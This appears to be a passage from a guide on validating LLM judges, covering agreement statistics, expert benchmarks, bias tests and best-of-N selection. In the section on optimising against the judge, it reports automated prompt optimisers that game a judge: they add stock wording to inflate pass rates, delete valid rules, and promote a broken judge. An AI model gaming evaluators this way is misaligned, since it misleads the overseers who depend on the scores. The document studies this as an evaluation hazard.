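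In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) used far fewer labels to build a judge for ChatInvent, an AstraZeneca assistant that answers chemists' requests by running specialist software. Five experts rated 30 of its answers on three-level scales for completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the assistant stayed within its scope. The researchers tried four models as the judge and chose Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed best overall with the experts' majority vote. A program then used 20 of the rated answers to add examples to the judge's prompt, and the researchers tested the new prompt on the other ten. Alignment, which gives full credit for a match and half credit for a rating one level off, rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

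Ten answers with four ratings each give 40 scores, so the gain amounts to a net five ratings moving one level closer to the experts. If those five were on different answers and nothing else changed, chance would move all five in the same direction one time in 16. The researchers had also used all 30 answers to choose the model, so the ten were not entirely unseen. Even a perfect result would have proved little more, because a judge that is right on all ten answers could still be wrong on as many as 31% of new ones. By majority vote, none of the 30 answers failed on relevance or clarity, so these labels cannot show whether the judge would notice such a failure.

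Scores from such small samples are unstable. Before tuning, the judge was one level off on 16 of the study's 120 ratings across all 30 answers, an alignment of 0.93. It scored only 0.80 on the ten test answers, so either these were unusually difficult or the researchers ran the judge differently. In either case, the 0.13 difference is twice the gain from tuning.

The judge was still useful for finding faults. On 70 further questions, code confirmed that the assistant had run the right software 90% of the time, but the judge rated only 43% of the answers complete. The judge's explanations helped the researchers see that the assistant often ran the right tool but left the results out of its answer, usually the location of the output file. Anyone can confirm this by reading the answers, so the finding does not depend on exactly how closely the judge agrees with the experts.

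A judge's good performance on a final set is also evidence only about outputs like those in the set. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, repeatedly tuned judges on a stream of 500 human-rated chatbot replies from online shopping, then abruptly changed the mix of good and bad replies. With one tuning method, the judge's typical error was 58% lower than the original prompt's before the change, 12% higher just after it, and 25% lower after further tuning. All twelve combinations of judge model and tuning method lost some of their advantage at first, though a few lost very little. The experiment also provided a human rating for every reply immediately, which few teams could afford.

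### Position, length and family

Kleinkop and colleagues list three biases that earlier research found in LLM judges. A judge may favour a reply because of its position in a pair, because it is long or fluent, or because it comes from the judge's own model family. Using a more capable judge model does not necessarily remove these biases.

Position bias affects pairwise comparison. Suppose the hospital's judge picks the first reply 60% of the time when two replies are equally good. If the team always puts the new version first, it will appear to win 60 to 40 even if it is no better. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same reply wins both times. Judging each reply separately, as DeShong and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

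Length bias can also distort verdicts when the judge assesses each output separately. The hospital's judge passes 40% of unacceptable drafts, but this could be an average of 55% for long drafts and 25% for short ones. A new prompt that made all the bad drafts long would then raise the judge's overall pass rate from 78.5% to 83%, with just as many bad drafts as before. The team can detect this bias by calculating the judge's error rates separately for long and short outputs. They can reduce it by adding a long failing example and a short passing one to the judge's prompt, and by using code to enforce a word limit.

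DeShong and colleagues tested whether judges favoured models from their own family. One version of their coach used a Qwen model and the other a Granite model, and the judges included a newer model from each family. If the Qwen judge favoured its own family, it should have scored the Qwen coach higher, relative to the Granite coach, than a judge from a third family, Gemma, did. Of 14 such comparisons, seven for each family, five differed in the expected direction, but none by enough to rule out chance. The test could have missed a modest bias. For following instructions, the margin of error included a preference by the Qwen judge of up to 0.08 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is about twice the biggest gap that any judge except Claude Sonnet 5.5 found between the two coaches on a scaled criterion.

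The usual remedy is a judge from another model family, at least as a control. *AI Evals* accepts using one model as both application and judge, provided the judge does well against expert labels. Those labels can also reveal biases specific to one criterion. Granqvist and colleagues' untuned judge was stricter than the experts in all seven disagreements about completeness and more generous in all four about clarity. In four of the completeness disagreements, the answer lacked a table column that the written instructions asked for. In two of those four, an expert had noticed the omission and still rated the answer complete. Rewording the instructions would probably do more to reduce these disagreements than changing the judge model.

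### Screening judges before asking experts

DeShong and colleagues compared five judges before they had any expert ratings. Dental-hygiene teachers have little time to provide ratings, so the screening was meant to reserve that time for promising judges. Three of the judges can run on an institution's own computers, which keeps confidential information in-house. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, are commercial services included as a reference. Each judge rated 1,200 answers on seven criteria.

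The researchers first checked whether the judges' scores were usable. The Gemma judge failed to return 1.6% of its scores, and 8% of the Qwen judge's scores fell between the permitted levels. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer full marks for following instructions in four of the six batches. None of these problems disqualified a judge. The researchers also looked at 35 answers from the Qwen coach that ran until they hit the length limit, nearly all of which ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Four judges rated these answers much less relevant than the others, but the Granite judge rated them almost the same, with an average of 0.98 compared with 0.99 for the rest.

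The next step compared how the judges ranked answers. The researchers kept a local judge if, on most criteria, its agreement with the two commercial judges was not clearly lower than their agreement with each other. They dropped the Granite judge, which fell clearly short on six of the seven criteria, and kept the Qwen and Gemma judges, which each fell short on only one. The test for family bias removed no judges. The last step checked whether the choice of coach depended on the judge. No criterion separated the two coaches under the researchers' rule. The researchers provisionally chose the Granite coach, which led in 29 of 35 comparisons, partly because of the Qwen coach's broken answers.

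This procedure can reject a judge that misses obvious defects, but it cannot detect errors that all the judges share. If every judge made the same mistake in classifying gum disease, they would all agree and pass. A local judge that was more accurate than the commercial ones could fail for disagreeing with them. Noisy data also make the test easier to pass. On relevance, the Gemma judge's rank correlation with the commercial judges was 0.16 lower than theirs with each other, but it passed because the margin of error around that difference just reached zero.

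Disagreement between judges is equally hard to interpret without experts. GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged invented claims in 39 answers, which could be false alarms or real errors that the other four judges missed. DeShong and colleagues plan to include these answers in the expert review, without showing the experts the judges' scores.

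## Testing the judge against experts

Once the judge's prompt is fixed, the team runs the judge on the final set of expert-labelled outputs and counts how often it agrees with the experts. A high agreement rate is weak evidence on its own, because two raters who pass most outputs will often agree by chance.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach if each kept the same overall pass rate but gave verdicts at random:

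kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The hospital's judge passes 78.5% of drafts and the clinicians pass 70%, so by chance both would pass 54.95% of them (0.785 × 0.70). The same method gives the other rows.

| Verdicts | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 66.5% | 54.95% |
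| Both fail | 18.0% | 6.45% |
| Only the judge passes | 12.0% | 23.55% |
| Only the clinician passes | 3.5% | 15.05% |
| Agreement (first two rows) | 84.5% | 61.4% |

Kappa is therefore (0.845 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or 0.60. The agreement rate is 0.25 higher than kappa, a difference that *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judge models, calls "kappa deflation".

The next table shows what happens when the mix of drafts changes but the judge's sensitivity (95%) and specificity (60%) stay the same.

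| Acceptable drafts | Agreement, hospital's judge | Agreement, passing everything | Kappa, hospital's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 70% | 84.5% | 70% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 91.5% | 90% | 0.54 |
| 98% | 94.3% | 98% | 0.27 |

If 90% of drafts are acceptable, a judge that passes every draft agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time, almost as often as the hospital's judge does. If 98% are acceptable, it agrees more often than the hospital's judge, even though it never catches a bad draft and its kappa is 0 in every row.

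Skewed labels also distort kappa. The hospital's judge recognises good and bad drafts equally well in every row, but its kappa falls to 0.27 when bad drafts are rare. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two sets of ratings on one criterion matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11 because one rating accounted for most of the data.

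Some researchers therefore use coefficients that correct for chance differently. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses validation sets that deliberately contain mostly one kind of answer. Instead of kappa, it reports the agreement rate and two of these coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. Both coefficients are poor tools for detecting a useless judge. When 90% of drafts are acceptable, a judge that passes every draft scores 0.80 on PABAK and 0.89 on AC1.

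*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) instead recommends the average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not depend on the mix of drafts and gives the judge that passes everything a chance-level score. However, this average treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, and it is imprecise when failures are rare. If a random sample of 200 drafts contained 20 bad ones and the judge failed 12 of them, its true specificity could be from about 39% to 78%. The most useful report gives the counts behind the first four rows of the kappa table, from which readers can calculate any of these measures.

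Teams also need these figures for each criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 across the judges, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

### Experts as the benchmark

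How high a judge's kappa needs to be depends on how well experts agree with one another. If two clinicians rating the same drafts have a kappa of 0.60, the hospital's judge agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. If their kappa is 0.90, the judge is clearly worse than a second clinician.

OpenAI made this comparison for GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare unlabeled work from a model and a professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the researchers also built an automated grader on GPT-5. They scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional's work as 0. They measured agreement as one minus the difference between two raters' scores, averaged over the comparisons. Agreement was 65.7% between the grader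 and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

The gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Measured above that floor, the grader's agreement with experts was at most about three-quarters of the experts' agreement with each other. The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's own strong models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own answers. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, such as those that required internet access, because the grader could not assess them reliably. They still recommend expert grading and do not consider the grader a full substitute for it.

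*MKA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out professional tasks, uses the same measure for a narrower question. Its raters decided whether 50 pieces of work met each criterion on a list. The judge agreed with human raters on 96.2% of verdicts, and the humans agreed with one another on 99.8%. The judge reached 96.4% of the human level, but it disagreed with a human 19 times as often as two humans disagreed. Agreement was much higher than in GDPval, probably because checking a specific requirement is easier than choosing between two long documents.

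*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a medical study similar to the hospital example, also used a narrow task. An LLM judge and physicians sorted real exchanges between surgical patients and an AI system into the same four categories. They agreed on 93.1% of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852.

A judge's kappa with an expert can be close to the kappa between experts even when the judge often differs from them on outputs they agree on. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when users challenge their answers. One expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of the same ones. Kappa for whether the model had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its claim was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. But when both experts agreed on this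 criterion, the judge gave the same label only 44.9% of the time, compared with at least 84% on the other criteria. The figure rose to 85.2% after the researchers merged the four options into keeping or dropping the claim, so the judge seems to have drawn the finer distinctions differently. Outputs on which experts agree are therefore worth checking separately.

### The alternative annotator test

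*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a yes-or-no decision about whether a judge can replace a human rater. At least three people rate a sample of outputs, usually 50 to 100. The hospital would pay $6,000 for three clinicians to rate the same 100 drafts.

The team first leaves out one clinician and compares both that clinician and the judge with the other two. On each draft, it scores the judge and the left-out clinician separately, each by the share of the other two clinicians who gave the same verdict. It then counts the drafts on which the judge scored at least as high as the clinician, and those on which the clinician scored at least as high as the judge, so ties count for both.

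Suppose the judge and this clinician give the same verdict on 84 of the 100 drafts, which count as ties. On the other 16, the remaining clinicians side with this clinician on eight and with the judge on four. They disagree with each other on the last four, which also count as ties. The judge therefore does at least as well as the clinician on 92 drafts, and the clinician does at least as well as the judge on 96.

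The team then subtracts an allowance, called ε, from the clinician's share to account for the clinician's higher cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, the clinician's 0.96 becomes 0.76, and a t-test shows that the judge's 0.92 is higher by more than chance would explain. The team repeats the comparison for each clinician and adjusts for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the clinicians.

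The allowance largely determines the result. If all three comparisons produced the counts above, the judge would pass with an allowance of 0.2 and fail with 0.1. In the researchers' data, models failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when above 0.3. The suggested values also give a judge the most room for error when it replaces experts. A team should choose the allowance before it sees the results, based on how much harm a wrong verdict could do.

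Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a basic prompt, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed. On two datasets of restaurant reviews labelled by crowd workers, 11 of 12 passed. On the three datasets with expert labels, only two of 18 passed, even with the larger allowance. However, these tasks also differed in other ways. Better prompts helped, and at least one model eventually passed on nine of the ten datasets. Results also varied by criterion. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on colour, but they did poorly on shape. Stronger models have since replaced all six.

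The basic test also has the base-rate problem. Suppose three clinicians agree on all 100 drafts and find 90 of them acceptable. A judge that approves every draft ties with each clinician on 90 and loses on ten. The clinician's lead is only 0.1, within the allowance of 0.2, so the judge passes the test. Something similar happened with a dataset of summaries, where experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores did much better on this criterion than the others, though its scores across the whole dataset barely correlated with the experts' (0.12). Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. If the acceptable and unacceptable drafts counted equally as groups, the clinician's lead would be 0.5 and the judge would fail.

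Each person must also rate enough outputs. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate only ten pairs each, so its comparisons with individual raters were too imprecise to support any conclusion. When only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest checking whether the judge or a group of non-experts agrees more closely with that expert. This could have helped the university team whose developers took over the rating from its teaching consultants. The choice of non-experts matters, because a weak group makes the judge look good by comparison.

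*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor for cases in which different people rate different outputs. For each output, a program draws three human ratings and replaces one at random with the judge's. Over many resamples of the data, it compares agreement in the human panel and the mixed panel using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works with more than two raters. The judge passes if the results show with 95% confidence that the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. If the clinicians' alpha is 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's must stay above 0.56. The judge that passes everything would now fail, because the clinicians' alpha is 1 and the mixed panel's would be 0.47.

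Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt, and the dataset affected the result more than the judge or the prompt did. On a set of images with independently known labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. The 36 less accurate combinations all failed. This is good evidence that the test works when the right answer is clear. When people barely agree, even random labels can pass, so the researchers recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

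### When experts legitimately differ

Experts may disagree because one of them missed a line in the record or because the criterion is vague. Discussing the case or clarifying the criterion can resolve these disagreements. In other cases, both verdicts are reasonable. For example, if a draft advises a patient with a mild rash to wait two days before booking an appointment, one clinician might send it and another might offer an appointment immediately.

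Under a majority vote, one of these verdicts would count as an error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes an alternative in which raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. A clinician could mark both pass and fail for the reply about the rash, and the team would accept either verdict from the judge.

Ratings can also differ between groups of raters. Omar and colleagues examined safety ratings of chatbot conversations from 13 overlapping groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed against all the raters together, but three of them failed among Latinx raters, and only one passed in every group. If the hospital's doctors and nurses had different standards, a judge could likewise pass overall while matching only the larger group. The hospital could run the test separately for each profession, with at least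 three raters from each, but it would first have to decide whose standard the assistant should meet.

### Clinical answers in Rwanda

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) tested five LLM judges on answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The roughly 3,000 answers, in English or Kinyarwanda, came from local clinicians and five language models. Six other Rwandan clinicians worked in two groups of three. In each group, two rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, then discussed any scores more than a point apart with the third.

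The researchers considered a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four of the 11 criteria. No other single judge met it on more than three, but a weighted combination of three judges met it on five. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the clinicians on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight.

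The judges were much more consistent than they were accurate. Repeated runs of the same judge had an average kappa of 0.90. Pairs of different judges averaged 0.53, pairs of clinicians 0.32, and pairs of one judge and one clinician 0.22. Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy because a judge can be consistently biased, for example by always preferring the first of two replies. The low kappa between judges and clinicians matters even for the criteria on which a judge was equivalent, because two raters can give the same average score and still disagree about which answers are good.

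The clinicians found potential demographic bias in some answers, but all five judges gave virtually every answer a perfect score for bias, so adding more of these judges would not have helped. The judges were far cheaper, with the most expensive costing about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician.

The clinicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because the clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured its own model family. The judges used a simple prompt with four examples, and newer models or a more carefully built prompt might do better. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's HealthBench, in which GPT-4.1 matched experts on all 34 criteria. For HealthBench, clinicians had written specific yes-or-no criteria for each case, which may be easier to apply than a general scale from 1 to 5.

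### Executive decisions in Europe

In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), the judge agreed with experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other, but it still gave misleading scores. Forty-seven business experts wrote 413 questions based on real cases, such as staffing decisions that require consultation with a works council. Two experts graded each answer from six models using a general five-part scale and a checklist for that question, and also ranked the answers. This took more than 4,000 hours. A judge using DeepSeek v4-Pro then did the same grading.

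The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the explicit rankings, tau was 0.34 between two experts and 0.47 between the judge and an expert. The judge's average scores also put the six models in the same order as the experts' scores did. But the judge exaggerated the differences between models, giving the best one 4.54 out of 5 when the experts gave it 4.14, and the worst one 2.72 when the experts gave it 3.04.

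Arnal and colleagues argue that these exaggerated differences produced the higher correlation. This is doubtful because tau depends only on the order of the answers, which does not change when the scores spread out. A likelier explanation is that each expert has preferences that the others do not share. A judge that applies the experts' shared standard more consistently than they do can agree with each expert better than the experts agree with each other. Such a judge can still be wrong about how good the answers are. The study tested only one judge, and others may not exaggerate differences in the same way.

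### What a successful validation covers

A judge that passes the alternative annotator test can take the place of one more rater of the same kind, provided the human ratings came from a sound procedure. Its average score can still be wrong. If three clinicians always agreed, the hospital's judge would probably pass on a sample of 400 drafts, because its error rate of 15.5% is below the allowance of 20%. Its estimate of the assistant's pass rate would still be 8.5 points too high. The hospital could use the judge to find weak drafts, but it would have to correct the estimate before publishing it. Even a judge that agrees well with experts may save few of the expert labels needed for that correction, because *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that a judge no more accurate than the system it rates can at best halve the number needed.

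The result also applies only to similar outputs, criteria and systems. In the Rwandan study, one judge, MedGemma, gave average scores that were 0.24 points further from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda than in English. GDPval's grader was less reliable on strong models from its own family, so a judge that works well on an early version of an assistant may do worse on a later one with subtler faults. If the hospital has validated its judge for detecting contradictions of the record in one model's English replies, it would need new clinician labels before relying on the judge to assess Spanish replies, tone, or drafts from a different model.

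## Using judge scores to choose between versions

A judge with the same error rates on both versions still shows which is better, but it shrinks the difference. With the hospital judge's multiplier of 0.55, a true gain of 5 points appears as 2.75. If each version is tested on a separate sample, an 80% chance of detecting this gain requires about 3,300 drafts per version with the judge, compared with 1,250 with clinicians. The judge is still far cheaper, at $66 per version compared with $25,000 for clinicians.

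### When a change alters the judge's errors

As in the earlier example, a prompt can raise the score without improving the replies. If it only makes bad replies more persuasive, so that the judge passes 50% of them instead of 40%, the score rises by 3 points. If it also lowers the true rate from 70% to 65%, the score still rises by 0.75 points, and the hospital would adopt a worse assistant.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge error that could mislead a team comparing versions. The judge rated a program's robustness 4 out of 5 and praised its conventional style, but an expert gave it 1 because the program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. If a prompt edit made a coding agent's code more conventional but left such faults in place, this judge would probably score the new version higher.

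Checking directly for such a shift takes a lot of clinician time. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, clinicians would need about 385 bad drafts from each version, which means reading nearly 1,300 random drafts per version. With that many labels, the hospital could compare the versions without a judge. A check that requires less reading is to run both versions on the same messages and have clinicians read only the drafts where the judge's verdict changed. If they reject most of the drafts that newly pass, the gain is probably not real. This check misses changes in quality that don't change the judge's verdicts.

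### Picking the best of many versions

Even when the judge's error rates are constant, choosing the highest of many scores produces an apparent gain. Suppose the hospital tries 20 equally good prompts, and the judge rates a separate sample of 200 drafts from each. Every version has an expected score of 78.5%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The highest of the 20 scores averages about 84%, which is 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of versions and drafts.

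| Equally good versions | Best score, 200 drafts each | Best score, 5,000 drafts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 79.2% |
| 20 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 80.0% |

A team that knew about the 0.55 multiplier could make matters worse by dividing the 5.4-point gain by it and reporting a true improvement of nearly 10 points.

Usually some versions really are better than others. Suppose the true pass rates of the 20 versions have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 200 drafts each, the winner's score is on average 5.8 points above the mean score, but its true rate is only 1.3 points above the mean true rate. With 5,000 drafts each, the winner's true rate is on average 3.3 points above the mean, close to the 3.7 points the hospital would gain from always choosing the best version. The larger test costs $2,000 in judge fees instead of $80, which is still less than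 200 clinician labels would cost.

Running every version on the same messages also reduces noise, because some messages are harder than others for any version. Suppose two versions answer the same 200 messages and the judge gives both the same verdict on 180. On the other 20, the new version alone passes 14 times and the old version alone passes six times. The new version leads by 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2, compared with 4.0 for two separate samples of 200. Separate samples would have to be about three times as large to match that precision. The lead is still weak evidence, since 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 12% of the time.

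Pairing also shrinks the false gain from picking the highest-scoring version. If any two of the 20 equally good versions received different verdicts on 10% of the messages, the top score would exceed the average by about 3 points instead of 5.4.

The remaining false gain disappears if the team scores the winner once on a held-out set of messages that played no part in the choice. If all twenty versions were equally good, the winner's expected score there would again be 78.5%. But if the team scores its five best versions on a held-out set of 200 messages and keeps the highest scorer, that version's expected score rises back to 81.9%, even if all five are equally good. The team should therefore limit how often it uses the set, for example to one run per planned release. Once developers have read and fixed the failures in it, they should move those messages to the development set and collect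 new ones.

Held-out sets are often too small to show much. In one of Wahi's experiments, a program improved a prompt using 81 cases and kept 19 aside. The pass rate rose 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases and 10.5 on the 19, which Wahi considers unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is a net gain of two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case. Wahi's other held-out sets had only four to eight cases. One reason for small sets is that evaluation uses many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Evaluating the 100 cases took about 45 million tokens, while devising the change took about 15,000.

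The judge also has to stay the same throughout a comparison. If a supplier updated the model behind the hospital's judge and the judge began passing 45% of bad drafts instead of 40%, every version's score would rise by 1.5 points. The team can prevent this by requesting a dated version of the model, if the supplier offers one, and keeping the judge's prompt unchanged. When the team has to change the judge, it can use the new one to rescore the old version's saved drafts, which costs $100 for all 5,000.

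### Optimising against the judge

A program that searches for higher scores can exploit the judge's bias, no matter how large the samples are. Wahi ran such programs for several months, mainly on prompts for agents that review contracts. A language model rewrote the agent's prompt, and the program kept each edit that did not lower the score on the development cases.

One judge checked whether the agent's explanation of a fault matched a human reviewer's. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain terms, so the optimising model made the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage containing them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying faults. Scoring a held-out set with the same judge would not have exposed this, because the stock passage would have raised the pass rate there too. Detecting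 it requires expert labels or a measure that does not depend on the judge.

Errors in the reference labels can mislead an optimiser in the same way. In one case, a bug in the software that loaded human reviews marked some defective contracts as acceptable. The agent lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. Over six rounds, a program revised the prompt and compared the judge's ratings with reference labels.

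| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for one kind of memory leak | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another kind of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

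Only the last change, which stopped the judge from giving its score first, raised agreement above the starting level. Wahi argues that the judge had been making up reasons to justify a score it had already given. The hospital's prompt avoids this by asking for a critique before the verdict.

This evidence is weak. The last round matched five more repositories than the round before it and three more than the first, and Wahi ran each round once. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model tuned to come within 0.3 points of them on average labelled the other 39, so the table mostly shows how closely one model agrees with another. The fall in average error makes pure luck less likely, but the finding needs to be repeated with human labels and other judge models.

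The results also show that tuning can carry over poorly to new cases. The prompt that matched 51.9% of all the labels matched 12 of the 15 for the repositories used to tune it (80%), but only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Some of the gap may come from the labels, since engineers seem to have scored the tuning cases.

In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning scores that the software could read. The software silently recorded a 3 for everything. The constant 3 had an average error of 0.92 against the human ratings, compared with 0.96 for the original judge, so the program promoted the broken prompt.

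Researchers knew of the underlying problem before LLM judges became common. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which predict human preferences and whose scores are used to train other models. They found that when a model is trained too far against that score, the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Wahi's examples show a similar pattern in prompt editing, where the team trains no model and may not think of its edits as optimisation.

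Wahi's main remedy is to let deterministic checks overrule any model's approval. Measuring the result of each edit also mattered. Of 13 edits that the system blocked or reversed, six had an LLM reviewer's approval but lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

### Choosing among drafts for one message

The hospital could also use best-of-N selection, where its assistant writes, say, four drafts of each message and shows the one the judge scores highest. This requires a more accurate judge than comparing versions does, because errors on single messages no longer average out.

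*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well a judge's scores identify the best of several answers, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A GPT-5 judge scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores supplied with the data. But it picked the best answer only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would bring over guessing.

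Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was only 0.27. The overall correlation was higher partly because some prompts led to good answers from every model and others to poor ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A judge can follow those differences without being able to tell which of four answers is best. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of pairs tied.

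Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts. The last column shows what share of the possible improvement each judge achieved.

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
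| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation overstated every judge's ability to choose within a prompt. But it ranked the five judges in the same order as the final column, so it was a good guide to which judge to use. The correlation also depends heavily on the test material. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, the GPT-5 judge's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at separating the original four.

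When there were only two answers, asking the judge to compare them directly helped. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once when tokens were strictly counted. In a small trial closer to the hospital's case, where one model wrote all four answers, the judge's choices achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. That trial covered 24 prompts and used another model's scores as the reference.

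Translation researchers have found similar limits using human ratings. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin et al., 2026) tested how often judges picked the translation that human raters had scored highest out of eight. The test used about 200 English texts for each target language, Chinese and Russian, with human scores from the 2025 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Automatic metrics that score one translation at a time picked the best 11–18% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. LLM judges that compared every pair in both orders picked it 14–22% of the time for Chinese and 28–37% for Russian. The test does not separate the benefit of comparing pairs from the benefit of using an LLM.

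The human scores were also noisy. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correlation between the competition's annotators was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian. With human scores this noisy, even a very good judge would often seem to choose wrongly.

A judge this weak on single texts can still compare versions, because errors with no consistent direction average out over thousands of messages. Landesberg therefore accepts overall agreement as a suitable measure for comparing whole systems. Errors that consistently favour one system remain, and the 2025 competition is a large test of how much they matter.

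### Automatic and human rankings in a translation competition

WMT's organisers first ranked the 2025 entries automatically and used that ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human rating. For most pairs, they combined two LLM judges with three metrics trained to predict human scores. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the results might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to select one (re-ranking). Their output scores well on that metric and similar ones, whether or not people find it better. The organisers said human ratings would replace the automatic ranking.

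Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also rated, but the human ratings placed it in the leading group in only three. They placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in that group in 14. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training may have helped it in the automatic ranking, because it rewarded high scores from a larger version of one of the ranking's metrics and from an LLM judge that used the same method as the ranking's two judges. Running the ranking's judges on different models did not prevent the problem. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system, and was the best in 10 language pairs among entries limited to smaller, openly released models.

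The results also include a direct comparison of two related systems, Command A and CommandA-WMT, the latter evidently a version prepared for the competition. People rated both in eight language pairs. In the automatic ranking, 1 is best. Higher human scores are better, even for Korean, where the scores are negative. The last column names a winner only where the organisers' statistical ranges for the two systems do not overlap.

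| Translation | Automatic rank, Command A | Automatic rank, WMT version | Human score, Command A | Human score, WMT version | Better according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
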